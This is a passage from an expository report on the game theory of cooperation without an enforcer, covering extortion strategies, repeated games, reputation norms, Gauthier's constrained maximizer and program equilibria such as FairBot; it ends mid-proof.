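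Small steps of this kind can lead to a bad outcome. Suppose two of the three Narrow players switch to Broad, one after the other. Everyone still gets 5 after each switch. The last Narrow player can now get 6 by turning Unjust, which leaves the others with 3 each. One of them can then raise its payoff to 4 by turning Unjust too, which leaves the first Unjust player with 4 and the remaining Broad player with 1. This is also an equilibrium, since the Broad player would get 0 from either alternative. The total has fallen from 15 to 9, and even the exploiters get less than the 5 they started with.

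The game also casts doubt on Gauthier's claim that equally rational people would all be narrowly compliant. In one equilibrium, each of the three players chooses Unjust with a probability of about 71 per cent and Broad otherwise, so nobody is ever Narrow. Each gets about 2.2 on average, while a player who switched to Narrow would get only about 1.3. All three would prefer universal narrow compliance, but no player can bring it about alone.

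### Refusing those who don't refuse

Koons's solution is to punish the free riders too. Under his rule of *recursively narrow compliance*, an agent cooperates only if it gets at least a fair share and all its partners follow the same rule. The definition refers to itself, but he shows that this is harmless by building the definition up in levels. Agents at level 0 have ordinary narrow compliance. Agents at level 1 insist on fair terms and deal only with agents who meet the level 0 standard, agents at level 2 deal only with those who meet the level 1 standard, and so on. An agent follows the full rule if it meets the standard at every level.

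If the Narrow players adopt this rule, they stop dealing with Broad players, so a Broad player facing two of them gets 0 instead of 5. Turning Unjust also pays 0. Each player therefore has a strong reason to follow the rule when the other two do, which makes universal fairness a stable equilibrium.

The rule is expensive when not everyone follows it. If two players follow it and the third is Broad, the followers get 2 each and the Broad player gets 0, whereas all three would have got 5 under ordinary narrow compliance. One follower facing two Broad players gets nothing. Suppose each of the other players follows the rule with probability *q* and is otherwise Broad. Following it then earns

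5*q*² + 4*q*(1 − *q*),

while being Unjust earns

8*q*(1 − *q*) + 6(1 − *q*)².

Following the rule is the best choice only if *q* is above about 0.61. The rule replaces a free-rider problem with an assurance problem, in which each agent needs to be confident enough in the others. The equilibrium with two Unjust players and one Broad player also remains, so players who start there have no individual reason to leave.

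The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a less demanding rule, the level 1 rule, whose followers refuse to deal with broad compliers but accept ordinary narrow ones. Koons objects that this only moves the free riding up a level, because ordinary narrow compliers benefit from the pressure on broad compliers without helping to apply it. People would have reason to slide back to ordinary narrow compliance, then to broad compliance, and finally to injustice.

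The full rule avoids this slide but requires agents to know a great deal about each other. An agent must know whether a partner treats it fairly, whom that partner would deal with, whom those agents would deal with, and so on. Agents that are only translucent will make mistakes about this, and each mistake breaks up a fair partnership.

Gauthier himself thought agents should accept some unfair terms. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) quotes a passage in which he puts mutual benefit ahead of narrow compliance. A deal need only be as fair as it can be while leaving everyone better off than without it. In the guns-and-butter example with unequal productivity, A should therefore compensate B for accepting secure property, even if A thinks it fair for each to keep what it makes. A could give B slightly more than B expects in anarchy and still have almost four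 times what A itself expects there. But this compensation rewards B for being good at seizing things, the sort of behaviour narrow compliance was supposed to discourage.

### Extorting an opponent who maximizes its own payoff

A player who always works out which choice gives it the highest payoff won't keep cooperating with someone who always defects, but it can still be exploited. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that when a Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated indefinitely, one player can commit to a strategy that makes full cooperation the other's best reply and still take most of the gains.

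A player using an *extortion strategy* keeps its surplus over the payoff from mutual defection at a chosen multiple of the other player's surplus. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a formula for a simple version. In the running game, an extorter with a multiple of 3 cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player has cooperated, and never after the other has defected.

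To see why this works, note that a player's payoff in any round is 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. Suppose the victim cooperates in a share *v* of all rounds. In the long run, the extorter will cooperate in a share 5*v*/7. Their average payoffs are then:

- extorter: 1 + 2*v* − 5*v*/7 = 1 + 9*v*/7
- victim: 1 + 10*v*/7 − *v* = 1 + 3*v*/7

The extorter's surplus is three times the victim's for any *v*, no matter when the victim cooperates or how much of the past it remembers. Since the victim's payoff rises with *v*, its best reply is to cooperate every time. It then gets 10/7 (about 1.43), and the extorter gets 16/7 (about 2.29).

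Other multiples give the following results against a victim who always cooperates.

| Multiple | Chance that the extorter cooperates | Extorter's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 57% | 2.43 | 1.14 |

With a multiple of 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. As the multiple grows, the extorter's payoff approaches 2.5, but the victim's approaches 1, which is what it would get if both always defected. An extorter has to leave the victim some gain, or the victim has no reason to cooperate.

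Press and Dyson also simulated victims who improved their strategies in small steps, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an extortion multiple of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, the victims eventually gave the extorter its highest possible score, about 3.94, and got 1.59 themselves. Every other run they tried had the same result, but they had no proof that such learners always reach this outcome. They advised an extorter facing such an opponent to leave its strategy running.

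The victim's prospects improve if the extorter might change its strategy. Press and Dyson compared this situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In the running example with a multiple of 3, a victim who defects in every round gives up 3/7 of a point per round, while the extorter loses 9/7. If the extorter gives in and both sides cooperate fully, the victim gets 4/7 of a point more per round than it did under extortion, so three rounds of full cooperation would make up for four rounds of refusal. If the extorter never gives in, the victim loses points by refusing and never recovers them.

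Experiments suggest that extortion works better when people don't expect the extorter to change. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computers programmed to be either extortionate or generous. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extorting programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have earned them. This fits the theory, since punishing a program that can't respond makes little sense. Human extorters may be stubborn too. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes extorters whose partners couldn't discipline them when players earned a bonus for outscoring their partner.

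### Extorters and generous players in a population

Extorters do badly against each other. When two of them meet in the running game, each cooperates in only five sevenths as many rounds as the other. In the long run, this is possible only if both stop cooperating, so each gets 1. As an extortion strategy spreads through a population, it meets itself more often, which limits its success.

Extortion can persist if there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit. With a multiple of 3, Hilbe and colleagues' formula gives a stable mixture of 40 per cent extorters and 60 per cent unconditional cooperators. Everyone then averages about 1.77, compared with 2 if there were no extorters. Other strategies, including tit-for-tat, can invade this mixture.

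In simulations of larger populations, extorters never became the most common type, but they sometimes helped cooperation start. Extorters and defectors both get a payoff of 1 in a population of defectors, so extorters can spread there by chance. Once defectors are rare, players using win-stay, lose-shift do better than the extorters and take over.

Extortion did well in two special settings. In very small populations, it did well because beating a rival matters more than earning a lot. In pairs of separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, it did well because extorters never have to play against each other. In one simulation, the microbes evolved faster than their hosts and adapted by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the surplus. The hosts gained from changing slowly, because if they had adapted quickly, they would have been tempted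 to defect all the time against their newly cooperative partners, and the cooperation would have collapsed.

Within a single population, generosity is usually more successful. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, under which a player loses more than its partner when they fall short of the payoffs from mutual cooperation. In the running game, for example, a player could always cooperate after its partner cooperates and forgive a defection one time in five. A partner who always defects would then get 1.4, while the generous player would get only 0.8. But the partner would do better by cooperating, which would get it 2.

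Although a generous player never gets more than its partner and an extorter never gets less, generous players do better as a group because they get 2 each when they play each other, while extorters get 1. Stewart and Plotkin found that generous strategies could replace extortionate ones in all but the smallest populations. When their model allowed every strategy based on the previous round, evolving populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict.

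Generosity must be limited. In the running game, forgiving more than half of all defections would make defection profitable. Stewart and Plotkin's condition for resisting every possible invader is stricter. In a large population where payoffs only slightly affect which strategies people copy, a generous player's loss must be no more than about twice its partner's. For strategies like the one in the example, this means forgiving at most about one defection in five.

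### When predictability is an asset

The players who do well against these victims are also predictable. An extorter succeeds because the other side expects it not to change, and a victim can defend itself with the same kind of commitment. Suppose an extorter with a multiple of 3 meets a player who always copies its last move. Every time the extorter fails to return cooperation, its partner defects in the next round, and eventually neither cooperates. The extorter gets 1, when it could have had 2 by cooperating fully. If it knows how its partner plays, it has good reason to stop extorting. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) calls strategies that resist extortion in this way "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation.

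An agent is exploitable if it cooperates regardless of how others behave or what terms they offer. An agent whose cooperation depends on these things usually benefits when others know its policy. A narrow complier who keeps her standards secret may be offered 1 unit out of 10, reject it and end up with nothing. If the other party had known that she would refuse, it would have had reason to offer 5.

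But two firm and predictable agents can still fail to cooperate if they insist on different terms. Koons gives an example in which each agent will cooperate only on its own standard of fairness, which would give it 3 and the other agent 2. If both insist, both get 0.

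## When can repeated dealings and reputation replace an enforcer?

Agents who may meet again can deter cheating by cooperating only with those who cooperate. A cheater then risks losing the gains from future cooperation, and this risk can discourage cheating much as a fine would, without needing a court. The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely the agents are to meet again, how quickly they notice cheating, and how many of them are involved.

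### How likely another meeting must be

Suppose that after every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability δ that the same two players meet again. Each plays a strategy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 2 now, 2δ from the next round, 2δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

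2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At that value the players expect to play only two rounds, so the relationship needn't be long. Punishing a defector also requires no sacrifice, since defecting is the best reply to a defector.

Impatience has the same effect as a low chance of meeting again. If another round is 90 per cent likely but an agent values payoffs in that round half as much as today's, the effective δ is 0.45 and the agent will cheat.

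Taylor thought that threatening to retaliate for ever was implausible. Shorter punishments can work, but they need a higher δ. Suppose that after a defection both players defect for a fixed number of rounds and then resume cooperating. The cheat gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each round of punishment. Three rounds of punishment deter cheating if δ is at least about 0.54, and two rounds if it is at least about 0.62. One round is enough only if the next meeting is certain. Tit-for-tat works with a δ of one half because a cheat who wants to restore cooperation must first cooperate while the other player defects, and so loses 2 points rather than 1.

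Delay is more damaging. Taylor expected cooperation to require more patience when agents are slow to respond. In the running game, if a cheat can exploit its partner for *k* rounds before the partner reacts, cooperation requires δ^*k* to be at least one half. For five rounds, δ must be at least 0.87, and for ten rounds at least 0.93.

### A known last round

Reasoning back from a known last round undoes cooperation only if the players have common knowledge of rationality. To defect in the first of 100 rounds for this reason, a player must be confident that the other player is rational, that the other player is confident that the first is rational, and so on through a very long chain.

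A small doubt about how the other player will behave can break this chain of reasoning. Suppose A thinks B will probably defect in every round of an *N*-round game, but that there is a probability *p* that B will cooperate until A defects. If A always defects, its expected payoff is *N* + 2*p*. If A instead cooperates in the first round, continues as long as B does, and defects in the last round, its expected payoff is *N* − 1 + *p*(*N* + 2). The second plan is better when *p* is above 1/*N*, so in a game of 100 rounds a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough. A rational B then has reason to act like a conditional cooperator for most of the game, so that A keeps believing B may be one.

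In the early 1980s, economists proposed that cooperation in finite games can arise when players suspect that others may be irrational. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that varying the kind of irrationality players suspect, while keeping its probability tiny, can produce every outcome that is possible in the endless game. Such doubt therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theory doesn't predict that players will cooperate.

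The backward argument also requires a game with only one equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that when a game has several, players can use a good one as a reward and a bad one as a punishment, even if they know which round is the last. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and then the assurance game once. They plan to keep the peace in the second game if both cooperated in the first, and to attack otherwise. A player that defects in the first game gains 1 point there but loses 2 in the second, because mutual attack yields 2 points instead of 4. Cooperation in the first game is therefore self-enforcing.

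### The folk theorem

The most general result about repeated games is the *folk theorem*, which circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and the game has no known end, almost any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than its security level. (Strictly, the benchmark is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player, but this equals the security level in both running games.)

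The proof relies on permanent retaliation. The players settle on a pattern of play, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold that player down to its security level from then on. Departing might bring a short-term gain, but a patient player loses more afterwards.

In some games, punishing a player also hurts the punishers, so the threat may not be believable. Fudenberg and Maskin solved this for two players by making the punishment temporary and restarting it if either player fails to carry it out. With more players, their solution generally requires rewarding those who punished. These schemes deal with second-order free riders, but only if all players know the plan and can see who has followed it.

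The theorem removes one argument for the state, because patient agents who keep meeting can have peace as a self-enforcing agreement.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defection in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and so does permanent attack in the repeated assurance game. Many unfair arrangements are also equilibria. Suppose A defects in every third round while B always cooperates, and any other departure leads to permanent defection. A averages 2.33 per round and B 1.33, which is close to the split that an extorter with a multiple of 3 can impose. B does best to accept this if δ is above about 0.83, because after any departure it would get only 1 per round.

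Taylor was more optimistic about which equilibrium would prevail. He argued that when mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, mutual defection won't happen, because both players like it less and so neither would expect it. But Aumann and Sorin's example shows that players can get stuck in an equilibrium they both like less. Taylor also found no way to choose between equilibria when the players rank them differently.

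### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many outcomes, Axelrod tried to learn which strategies do well in practice. Around 1980 he invited people to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that chose at random. The program with the highest average score won.

The first tournament had 14 entries, and the winner was Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 strategies, in which entrants no longer knew how long matches would last. Tit-for-tat won again.

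Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's win to five properties. It was never the first to defect, it retaliated at once, it forgave as soon as its partner cooperated, it was simple enough for others to understand, and it wasn't designed to outscore its partner. It can't outscore anyone in a match, since it defects only after its partner has. It won because it did well with many partners, while more aggressive programs did badly against each other.

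Tit-for-tat's success depended a good deal on which other programs were entered. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate variant of tit-for-tat that can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. The programs cooperated unusually often, in 75 per cent of moves. Many entrants knew the first tournament's results and had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate well with it.

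Mistakes are tit-for-tat's main weakness. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns exploiting each other until another mistake occurs. In the running game, two such players defect on half their moves in the long run and average 1.5 instead of 2, however rare their mistakes are. Occasional forgiveness prevents most of this loss. If both players forgive one defection in five and make mistakes on 1 per cent of moves, they cooperate about 95 per cent of the time and average 1.95.

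When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, cooperation in the tournament fell from 75 to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat lost first place. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test was slightly unfair, because the entrants would probably have designed their programs to handle errors if they had expected them.

A wider field changed the ranking even without mistakes. In a tournament of 272 strategies, the best original entry came sixteenth. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer, and these cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker ones. Axelrod's advice not to be envious therefore suits a field of retaliators, but some exploitation earns a higher score when many strategies are exploitable. His case for reciprocity holds up better, since the strongest strategies still reciprocated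 both cooperation and defection.

### Larger groups

Taylor objected that tournaments match agents in pairs, whereas most collective action problems involve many people at once. In one of his examples, each of *N* agents can contribute one unit to a public good. Every unit produces *r* units of benefit, which all *N* agents share equally. If *r* is between 1 and *N*, this is a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent gets back less than one unit from each unit it contributes, yet everyone would gain if all contributed.

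Suppose each agent contributes as long as all the others did so in the previous round. Taylor showed that this is an equilibrium if δ is at least

(*N* − *r*) / ((*N* − 1)*r*).

Group size by itself hardly increases the patience agents need. With *r* = 5, the threshold is 0.11 for ten agents and 0.19 for a hundred, and it stays below 0.2 for any group size.

Cooperation is difficult to sustain in a large group because each agent's contribution must depend on everyone else's. If all the agents would tolerate one defector, any of them could defect without consequences, so universal contribution would no longer be an equilibrium. But if they tolerate no defectors, cooperation can break down after a single mistake. If each agent fails to contribute by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair completes a round without a mistake 98 per cent of the time, but a group of a hundred does so only 37 per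 cent of the time.

A smaller group within the population can sometimes sustain the good alone. With a hundred agents, *r* = 5 and δ = 0.9, Taylor's conditions allow 23 agents to keep contributing while the other 77 never do, provided each of the 23 would stop if any of the others did. A contributor then gains 0.15 units per round and a free rider gains 1.15. Each agent would rather be a free rider, and so has a reason to commit early to not contributing and leave others to make up the 23. Taylor compared this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, and concluded that we can't predict from theory whether enough contributors will come forward.

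Taylor thought the main obstacle in large groups was monitoring. Conditional cooperators need to know how many people contributed, though not who, and that number gets harder to observe as a group grows. Small communities with stable membership have the best prospects for cooperation. Even there, he expected that people would often need further rewards and punishments, which they could administer themselves without a central authority.

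### Reputation among strangers

In a large population, two agents may never meet twice. If they also know nothing about each other's past, a victim can't single out the cheat and can only become less cooperative toward everyone. Duffy and Xie (2016) cite a 1992 result by the economist Michihiro Kandori that cooperation among anonymous strangers is possible under some conditions, but becomes harder to sustain as the population grows and impossible in the limit.

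This changes when agents have information about the past. In *indirect reciprocity*, an agent that helps one stranger earns a reputation that leads other strangers to help it. In the usual model, a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players make this decision at once, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2.

The simplest rule, *image scoring*, gives donors a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat therefore damages its own reputation, and others may refuse to help it in turn. If agents help cheats just to keep a good reputation, the cheats prosper. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that the economist Robert Sugden's *standing* rule avoids this problem. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone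 else in good standing, so an agent can refuse a cheat without losing its own good standing.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule that labels agents good or bad according to what the donor did and the previous reputations of both parties. Eight of these rules, now called the *leading eight*, maintain high cooperation and resist invasion, even with some errors. The table shows the donor's new reputation under these eight.

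| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

Each of the three open cells can be good or bad, which gives the eight combinations. In all eight norms, a good agent can punish a bad one by refusing to help it and still keep its good reputation. A bad agent can recover its reputation by helping a good agent, so one lapse needn't exclude it forever.

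*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds, in a limiting case of its model, that all eight can be stable if the weight on the future is above *c*/*b*. In the running game this threshold is one half, the same as for two players who retaliate permanently. Reputation can thus replace repeated meetings with the same partner, at least when everyone agrees about who is good.

### When people judge differently

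People often disagree about each other's reputations because they see different things and misread some of them. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated populations in which agents formed their own opinions of one another. Each observer saw 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of those. Agents could follow one of the "leading eight" norms, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to copy whoever did best.

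Five of the eight norms sustained no cooperation. The most successful, *consistent standing*, prevailed 89 per cent of the time, but even when it was common, the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65 per cent. Four of the norms failed partly because they let defectors earn good reputations by refusing to cooperate with each other. A population of defectors could then have a fairly good reputation overall, and conditional cooperators had trouble becoming established in it.

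Disagreements also spread. Suppose Ann thinks Carl is good, Bob thinks he is bad, both think well of Dana, and Dana helps Carl. Under *stern judging*, one of the eight, helping a bad agent is bad, so Ann still approves of Dana but Bob doesn't, and they now disagree about Dana as well as Carl. Stern judging is among the most effective norms when opinions are public, but in the simulations with private opinions, agents who used it ended up judging each other more or less at random.

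These tests pitted each norm against only two rivals. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, used a supercomputer to simulate competition among all 2,080 distinct strategies of this complexity. When everyone could interact with everyone else, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. Cooperative norms arose, but unconditional cooperators, who were less affected by misjudgements, gradually replaced the followers of these norms, and defectors then took over.

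Cooperation did much better when agents interacted within groups of 50 and only occasionally copied outsiders. Nearly full cooperation evolved under a wide range of conditions, usually through a lenient norm. Under this norm, helping anyone is good, and refusing to help is bad unless a good agent refuses a bad one, so Ann and Bob would both still approve of Dana. A few groups of defectors survived, which kept unconditional cooperators from taking over everywhere else.

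Which norm works best therefore depends on how well agents share information. Murase and Hilbe note that stern judging succeeded in another model, where gossip gave the members of each group identical opinions. Without such agreement, agents need a norm that tolerates differences of opinion, or a reputation scale with more grades than "good" and "bad". *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* supports the second option, because a trusted agent then need not get a bad reputation from a single misjudged act.

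## Can it be rational to keep an agreement that nobody enforces?

Retaliation and reputation can't deter someone who will never meet the other party again and whose conduct nobody else will hear about. Breaking an agreement then looks safe, especially if the other side has already done its part, and the Foole would call it reasonable too. Gauthier argued that a rational person would still keep a fair agreement, even in a one-off dealing, provided that others can tell to some extent what kind of person she is.

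### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and B sees A's move before making its own. If A cooperates, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If A knows that B always takes the higher payoff, A will defect and each will get 1. If A knew instead that B would return cooperation, A would cooperate and B would get 2. B therefore gets one point less because it is willing to defect, even though defecting would give it the higher payoff if A cooperated.

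Gauthier called agents like B *straightforward maximizers*, because they always choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, given what others do. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a joint plan if it divides the gains at least roughly fairly (Gauthier had his own rule for this) and she expects to end up better off than if everyone had acted separately. She defects on people she expects to defect, but she keeps her word to someone who has already cooperated, even when she has nothing more to gain from them.

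If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would get 2 from each other, while straightforward maximizers would get 1 from everybody. Gauthier assumed only that people are translucent, so constrained maximizers sometimes fail to recognise each other and miss out on cooperation, and they sometimes cooperate with straightforward maximizers, who exploit them.

Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer manages to exploit one of them. Scale the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0, and write *u″* for mutual cooperation and *u′* for mutual defection. Both kinds of agent start from *u′*, and their successes and mistakes move them up or down from there:

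- constrained: *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*
- straightforward: *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

The constrained maximizer gains when she recognises one of her own kind and loses when someone exploits her. The straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting. Constrained maximization pays better when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses to straightforward maximizers, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. In the running game *u″* is 2/3 and *u′* is 1/3, so the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. The ratio must be above 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, above 3 if half is, and above 2 even if almost everyone is.

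Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and are exploited in 20 per cent of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. If they make up half the population, they average 1.3 points and straightforward maximizers average 1.2. If they make up a tenth, they average 0.9 and straightforward maximizers average 1.04. Constrained maximizers do better only when they make up more than a third of the population.

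Constrained maximizers who are in a minority can benefit from being more suspicious. If they demand better evidence, and this cuts *p* to 50 per cent and *q* to 5 per cent, they miss many chances to cooperate, but they now need to make up only a ninth of the population.

Gauthier argued in an earlier essay that constrained maximizers must do better than straightforward maximizers because only they have some chance of cooperating. In *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), the philosopher Joseph Heath points out that their gains from cooperating must also make up for their losses when others exploit them.

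### From the disposition to the act

Suppose the condition holds, and someone has become a constrained maximizer for that reason. Her partner has just cooperated, and she could now get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating. Gauthier argued that it's still rational for her to cooperate, because if it's rational to have a disposition, it's also rational to act on it.

Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, rejects the idea that a disposition is rational because having it is beneficial. He makes a similar point about desires. Suppose a person is sure that only people who don't want wealth gain it. She then expects her desire for wealth to keep her from gaining it, but the desire can still be rational, because its rationality depends on what wealth is and what it makes possible. Similarly, a person might have good reason to become someone who keeps her word, and still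 have no reason to keep it once her partner has cooperated.

A defender of Gauthier can reply that someone who would reconsider at the last moment was never a constrained maximizer, and that if people are translucent, others would often detect this and refuse to cooperate with her. She therefore can't count on being trusted while remaining free to betray that trust, but the reply doesn't show that betrayal would leave her worse off once she is trusted. The two sides disagree about whether to assess the rationality of each act separately or of whole policies, and the payoffs don't settle this. In practice, much depends on whether agents can bind themselves to a policy, and Heath complains that Gauthier never explained how people would do so.

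Gauthier revised his account in 2013, looking back on *Morals by Agreement*. He had presented cooperation as a constraint on maximizing. He now argued that when people interact, reason directs each of them to do their part in an efficient outcome that all could agree to, as long as the others do theirs. On this view, whether the act is rational no longer depends on the disposition behind it. But this won't persuade someone who thinks that being rational means getting the most for oneself. She can accept that everyone would do better if all followed Gauthier's standard, and still do better herself by breaking it.

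Another objection concerns the choice of disposition itself. The condition treats *r* as a fact about the world, but other people are choosing their dispositions too. With *p* at 80 per cent and *q* at 20 per cent, two people who choose at the same time can expect these payoffs in the running game:

| | B constrained | B straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **A constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **A straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

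This is an assurance game, in which it is an equilibrium for both agents to be constrained and also for both to be straightforward. A should choose to be constrained only if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is greater than one third. Gauthier's argument replaces a Prisoner's Dilemma over acts with an easier problem, an assurance game over dispositions, but the agents still have to solve it.

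Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly argues that Gauthier's reasoning works for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers, whose behaviour she can take as given. When two rational people face each other, he argues, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. Heath adds that people must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and that how well each of them can do this must be common knowledge.

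An agent can also have reason to be constrained if other agents' dispositions respond to its own. Sobel describes a three-person Prisoner's Dilemma in which two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 3 each, even though the third person exploits them by defecting. If one of the two became a straightforward maximizer, the other would stop cooperating too, and both would get 2. This example contradicts Gauthier's claim that cooperation fails unless its members exclude straightforward maximizers.

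In Heath's own proposal, agents are ordinary maximizers in a repeated game who defect only when doing so won't make others less likely to cooperate. He also rejects Gauthier's claim that such arrangements waste resources on enforcement, because rational agents never have to carry out a threat that works. Agents who make mistakes, however, do have to carry out threats. Heath's proposal explains much everyday honesty, but it gives no reason to keep a promise when nobody will ever know whether it was kept.

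### Why not fake it?

A straightforward maximizer would do best to pass for a constrained one. In Gauthier's condition, more convincing fakes mean a higher *q*. If fakes are as convincing as genuine cooperators, *p* equals *q* and the ratio *p*/*q* is 1, which is always too low to meet the condition. In the running game, genuine cooperators must be more than twice as likely as fakes to win a constrained maximizer's trust, however common genuine cooperators are.

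Constantly pretending to be a constrained maximizer is hard, and real constrained maximizers have strong reason to get better at detecting the pretence. They are least likely to detect someone who sincerely keeps nearly all her agreements but would break one to gain a kingdom. She has never had that chance, so her past conduct is exactly that of a constrained maximizer. Gauthier's argument is therefore weakest when the gain from breaking an agreement is very large, which is when the Foole thought injustice most reasonable.

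### Programs that read each other

Software can be far more transparent than people, since one party can give the other the text of its program. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If one player submits something else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so submitting this program is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, even though the players meet only once.

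When a player chooses a program to act for them, they have no chance to reconsider, so there is no gap between disposition and act. But something must guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that acts. Otherwise, a player could fake a disposition by showing one program and running another. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer provides this guarantee by running both players' programs, though it doesn't punish anyone.

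Program games also have as many equilibria as repeated games. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least its security level. These payoffs include the unequal split from the repeated game, in which A defects a third of the time while B always cooperates. Both players submit the same program, which plays this way if the two texts match and defects if they differ. B still averages more than 1, which is the most it could get by submitting a different program.

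Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are very fragile cooperators. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that such a program will refuse to cooperate with one that behaves identically but is formatted differently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of acceptable variants would help, but somebody would have to write it in advance.

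A more natural approach is for each program to run the other to see what it does. But if both do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. If the probability is 5 per cent, a chain of two such programs running each other is on average 20 programs deep. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates outright, and each program before it copies that cooperation. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector gets an average payoff of 1.1, when it could have earned 2 by cooperating.

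### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work out for themselves which opponents to cooperate with. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms (the standard ones for arithmetic) prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

It's much less obvious that two FairBots will cooperate with each other, but they do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself.

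1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. S would then be true.
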